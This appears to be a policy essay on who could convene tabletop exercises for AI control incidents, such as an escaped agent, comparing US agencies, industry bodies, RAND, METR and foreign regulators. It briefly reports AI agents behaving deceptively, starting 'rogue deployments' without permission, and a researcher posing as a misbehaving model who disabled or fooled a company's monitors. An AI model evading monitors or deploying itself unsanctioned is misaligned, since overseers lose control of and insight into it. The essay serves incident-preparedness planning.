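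CISA has the best record, since it ran the two AI exercises of 2024, but it has since shrunk. Roughly 1,000 people left in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said it had around 2,200 staff, according to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*.

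The agency has also lost influence. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos when other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. That weakens the main benefit of the 2024 exercises, which was that each side learned whom to contact, and some of those contacts have presumably left.

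Former officials object to the change. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, told Axios that the agency should help write the government's plan and not "sit back and wait to be given marching orders". Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, said CISA now lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers as it once did. Axios noted that some experts had doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts.

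The administration is now rebuilding what it cut. In late November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. But the president's budget for next year proposed removing as many as 766 jobs, and CISA still has no Senate-confirmed director. In November senators questioned the nominee, Michael LoSapio of Palantir, about the proposed cuts.

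CISA still knows the hospitals, utilities and local governments that an escaped agent might reach. It was also designing a replacement for the advisory council where companies used to discuss their weak points with officials. In February Nick Andersen, now CISA's acting director, said the replacement would let the agency set up working groups on particular topics, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A working group on AI control incidents could bring likely victims to an exercise, which no AI company is well placed to do.

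### The June order and the White House task force

The White House has taken over much of the work. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to agree with developers on voluntary tests of advanced models before release. The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026) reported that the administration had decided on its tests of hacking ability without explaining its measures, methods or plans for reporting results. In November The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about the framework.

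Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train a model to pass a test whose questions they had seen. But the rules for handling the results could be public without spoiling the test. The companies involved presumably know those rules, but a foreign government or a smaller developer does not, so it can't judge how the same officials would treat a weakness found in an exercise.

The order also led to a scheme for sharing information about software flaws, apparently the one now called Gold Eagle. According to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, the president told the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) to create it. CISA was not among them, although Mullin said in June that he wanted the agency "to be the leader in cybersecurity".

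On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. A few days earlier the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI had signed a one-page accord at the White House, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They promised internal tests, outside audits and board reviews, and agreed to "meet regularly" to set standards and best practices. Organisers could use one of those meetings for a tabletop exercise without negotiating a new agreement. The accord also includes SpaceXAI, which has not joined the Frontier Model Forum.

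The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days to report to the president, so the report is due in February 2027. The charter covers risks to energy, water, finance and emergency services, and whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents and ways to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Neither the Hindustan Times nor the CNA article mentions exercises.

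CISA has been absent here too. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. The White House does not seem to have answered them directly. Its November statement presented CISA's hiring and the task force as parts of one effort but, according to EdexLive, gave CISA no role in the task force. The task force does coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, among other departments, so the agency may contribute that way.

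The task force's vice chairs are a bigger problem for developers. One is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, so any mistakes a company made in a task force exercise would be visible to the head of an agency that is investigating the AI industry.

Planning an exercise takes about three months, and the officials involved may also change in that time. Sean Cairncross, the cyber director who carried out the June order, lost his job in November, and Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* notes that Democrats will take control of Congress in January. The task force would be more useful as a sponsor. It could ask the companies to attend and tell agencies to send their real duty officers, then let someone else run the exercise.

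### CAISSI and the NSA

The October practices ask developers to report control incidents to both CAISSI and the NSA's centre, so players in any realistic American exercise would have to call both. Many frontier developers already have a voluntary channel to CAISSI, as the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in June (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). It helps that CAISSI cannot punish developers, but its small staff and lack of a permanent leader are drawbacks.

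The NSA has far more people than CAISI and knows a great deal about intrusions. But it is an intelligence agency, so a developer with customers in Europe or Asia may not want it to run an exercise where staff describe how to break into the company's systems. CAISI could host instead, with the NSA as a player.

The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies may not agree on who should supervise frontier models. In May the blogger thezvi described them as fighting over this in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. An exercise could test whether they have settled it. The facilitator would have a developer report the same escaped agent to both, then see whether one asks for an immediate shutdown while the other wants to watch the agent for another hour.

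### The sharing centre that has not opened

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, working with what is now CAISSI and the National Cyber Director. It also asked CAISSI to help develop standards and response frameworks for AI incidents, and CISA to revise its incident playbooks to account for AI. NIST's May 2026 workshop and the October practices appear to result from the request to CAISSI.

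The centre has made less progress. In February 2026 Andersen said it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Agencies were still circulating a draft memo with several options and had no timetable. The centre would be the first of its kind for a technology instead of an industry, which may explain some of the delay, since a bank, a hospital and a model developer could all claim a place in it. No AI centre seems to have opened by early December.

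Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group", but parallel groups are appearing. The government has since launched Gold Eagle, and the NVIDIA-led alliance has proposed its own exchange for near-misses.

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres instead of creating a new one. Meserole also told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. IT-ISAC and Meserole's organisation both already run a channel, so they have an interest in the answer, but they have been right about speed so far, and a first exercise doesn't need to wait for the new centre.

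### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum could easily invite most of the leading American developers at once. Meserole says it has spent more than $10 million on research and has a policy against lobbying.

The Forum is a weaker choice for anything the public is meant to believe, because the companies in the exercise would be paying the body that writes the after-action report, and governments are not party to the sharing agreement. It is better suited to the parts that only companies need to see, such as a list of duty phone numbers, a common form for warnings and short exercises between members.

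### RAND, METR and other outsiders

A neutral body does not compete for customers or impose fines. RAND has the most practice at running crisis games about AI. Smith and colleagues report that RAND followed its "Robot Insurgency" series with seven more games, each two hours long, between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acting as policymakers faced a Chinese campaign that stirred up anger over AI and job losses, and then physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND paid for the games itself and published an after-action report. Its players have mostly been officials and analysts, though, so it has not yet shown that developers would speak openly in its games.

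Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR see the models' raw reasoning and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, which then decided which of its secrets METR could publish. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, but none had the right to approve it.

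METR also charted deceptive or overreaching behaviour by agents in its *Progress Report* (2026), based partly on incidents that companies had reported to it in private. In another part of the work, a METR researcher inside Anthropic acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost at once if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes.

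In the May report, METR judged that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. OpenAI's agents did something close to that within weeks. With this much inside knowledge, METR could write a much more realistic scenario than an organisation working from news reports.

The pilot has limits as a precedent. Any company could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to release its information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. Each company also dealt with METR separately, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. The pilot therefore shows that rivals will share information with the same outsider, but not that they will share it with one another. An exercise in which companies submit sealed answers from separate rooms would require them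 to trust only the outsider.

METR would still be an awkward host. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers. It is funded by donations but relies on the companies for access. When it studied Anthropic's pace of development this autumn, the company's redactions limited how much detail it could give, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a real emergency METR would probably be reading logs, so it should practise that in an exercise instead of running the exercise.

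On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 executives from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. The scenario was a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. In a sensible division of work, the Army issued the invitations and a non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, helped to design and moderate the event, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The companies came as potential suppliers of a defence, which is a much more comfortable role than explaining how their own AI agent escaped. Still, the organisers did not need a new law or institution to bring them together.

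### The candidates compared

The entries on trust and skill in this table are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Convener | Rivals' trust | Authority | Technical skill | Staff | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and JCDC | Fair, but contacts have left | Cannot order developers to attend | Strong on hacking, less so on AI agents | Around 2,200 in June, now hiring | Two AI exercises in 2024 |
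| CAISSI with the NSA's centre | Good for CAISSI, mixed for the NSA | Should receive incident reports, cannot order attendance | Strong together | CAISSI small, NSA large | October practices, no known joint exercise |
| White House task force | Low while an investigator helps to lead it | Reports to the president | Depends on other agencies | Not public | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | High among its six members | None over governments | Comes from its members | Depends on its members | Sharing agreement |
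| AI sharing centre | Depends on its design | None planned | None yet | None yet | None |
| RAND | Untested with developers | None | Strong on game design | Ample for small games | At least 11 crisis games |
| METR | High, one company at a time | None | Strongest on AI agents | Too few | Pilot with four rivals |

No single candidate does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to split the job, as the Army did. RAND or a similar body could write the scenario, run the exercise and keep the notes. The Forum would bring its members, and the White House could press SpaceXAI to take part. CAISSI, the NSA and CISA would each send the staff who would take the call in a real incident, and CISA could find a hospital or utility willing to play the victim. The host should not depend on the companies for its fee, or it will have the same credibility problem as the Forum.

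### A proposal from 2024

Two years before the Hugging Face break-in, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed a permanent federal unit in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. It would forecast dangerous AI abilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. They also recommended regular drills, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, routine interviews with developers' employees, and government auditors inside the companies. They based these proposals on three hypothetical crises: an AI system escapes control, a foreign actor steals model weights, and criminals get past a model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. In the escape scenario, worried employees don't know whom in government to contact.

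Parts of this now exist in another form. The October practices name two offices to receive reports, and a private organisation, METR, has put a researcher inside one company. The task force coordinates departments for as long as it lasts. But the government doesn't seem to have set up the permanent unit or a regular programme of drills.

A task force that delivers its report in February can recommend an exercise, but it takes a permanent body to check a year later whether the corrections were made. Britain's pandemic planners lost track of their lessons partly because staff moved on.

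### Britain, the European Union and China

In February 2026 Britain's technology department was asked how the government coordinates its preparations for a loss of control over AI. In his reply on 5 March, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, described UK AISI's research on whether models can evade human control and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment research, and said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He did not name a coordinating mechanism, a lead department or an exercise.

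Britain may well have plans that the minister chose not to mention, and its general emergency arrangements would handle an AI incident too. But research into whether a system might escape is not a plan for responding to an escape. When AISI had its own incident less than five months later, its staff, rather than any coordination across government, contained it. AISI is the natural British participant in a joint exercise, but it would need a partner from the part of government that handles emergencies.

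The European Union's AI Office has more authority than any of the American candidates because it enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Under the code of practice, developers define levels of risk, including at least one that no model has yet reached. They also estimate when their models will pass the highest level they have reached so far, so that authorities can plan ahead. Planners could turn those estimates into exercise scenarios. But developers will be more guarded in front of the AI Office because it can now seek fines. The code helps a little by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and organisers would want a similar promise for exercises.

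China has gone furthest in writing AI into its emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and follow the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

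Zhang and colleagues describe emergency preparedness for AI in China as underdeveloped, and most of the existing rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. The researchers are mainly interested in preventing disasters, and compare their work to fire-resistant building codes, not fire escapes. They do not describe any exercise in which Chinese developers and officials rehearsed responding to an escaped agent.

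### What a cross-border exercise needs

Experts at the Athens Roundtable in December 2025 pointed out that a model from one country can cause harm in a second while running on computers in a third. The Irregular cases nearly fit this pattern, since they involved American models and an Israeli contractor. If a developer in San Francisco discovered an escaped agent at 6 p.m. on a Friday in winter, it would be 2 a.m. on Saturday in London, 3 a.m. in Brussels and 10 a.m. in Beijing. An exercise should test who would answer a call at those hours.

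Governments already rehearse cross-border responses to nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, countries agreed a convention under which a state must quickly tell others about an accident that could spread radiation to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency tests the arrangement with exercises called ConvEx. The simplest only checks that each country's contact point replies. Others practise particular tasks, such as asking for help, and every few years the agency runs a full-scale exercise. NATO's Cyber Coalition, an elaborate exercise with 34 countries, shows that allies can also rehearse together for cyberattacks.

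AI officials could copy the simplest ConvEx test within weeks, without a treaty. Beyond that, the nuclear model no longer fits. A damaged reactor stays where it is, and its government usually knows about the damage early. An AI agent may be running in five countries, and the first to know is likely to be a company that has no duty to tell most of their governments. A cross-border AI exercise therefore has to include developers from the start.

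AI companies were already discussing such exercises by 2023. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI hosted with the University of California, Berkeley. Confidence-building measures are steps that rival states take to keep fear of one another from leading to war, such as setting up hotlines and inviting each other to watch military exercises. Participants recommended crisis hotlines, incident sharing and tabletop exercises for AI. Staff from OpenAI and Hugging Face co-wrote the paper, but the two companies evidently still had no working hotline in July 2026, when they took four days to learn that they were investigating the same attack.

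The workshop's more useful point is that measures like these are usually voluntary, involve few parties and can start small, so states that would not sign a treaty may try them. States dislike revealing what their technology can do, but a containment exercise hardly requires that, since a British official, for example, needs to know which accounts to close but not how the model works.

At the Athens Roundtable, most of the 36 experts from 12 countries wanted countries to agree first on common definitions, reporting standards and enforcement, so that companies could not exploit gaps between them. Others doubted that countries with different attitudes to risk would reach such an agreement. The Future Society recommends systems that can connect without being identical, and secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. This seems right for exercises, since China, the EU and American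 companies all grade incidents differently. Participants can keep their own scales, but they need a page that translates between them.

The Future Society also wants regulators to convene tabletop exercises, but it found that participants thought enforcement powers would damage the friendly relations through which the AI safety institutes get access to models. The institutes should therefore host the frank sessions, and regulators could join a separate exercise on reporting. The institutes' international network could convene exercises across borders, though its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests that its members have other priorities.

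Export control law could also be an obstacle, since an engineer who explains an unreleased model to a foreign official might be breaking it. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under that law, and the US government used it against two Anthropic models in June. Exercises can avoid the problem by using invented models, but the players should still have to ask what they could legally say about a real one.

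A sensible first event would be a relay exercise, which would take one morning and no travel. A developer in San Francisco reports a fictional escape by an AI agent to CAISI in Washington, which passes the report to UK AISI in London, which passes it to the AI Office in Brussels. Each office writes down what it believes has happened and what it would do next, and the organisers compare the last version with the first. If "the agent may have copied a password" has become "the agent has stolen passwords", or a time-zone error has moved the first alarm by an hour, the offices can revise the form they use.

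China probably won't join a relay like that soon. Wasil and colleagues suggest starting with unofficial talks between experts and agreed ways to pass on urgent warnings. A test call would require even less, because neither side has to describe an incident or admit a weakness. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team that helped write China's AI safety framework, may be the most promising team to call. Computer emergency teams in many countries already warn one another about ordinary cyberattacks, so a monthly call about AI would extend an existing practice.
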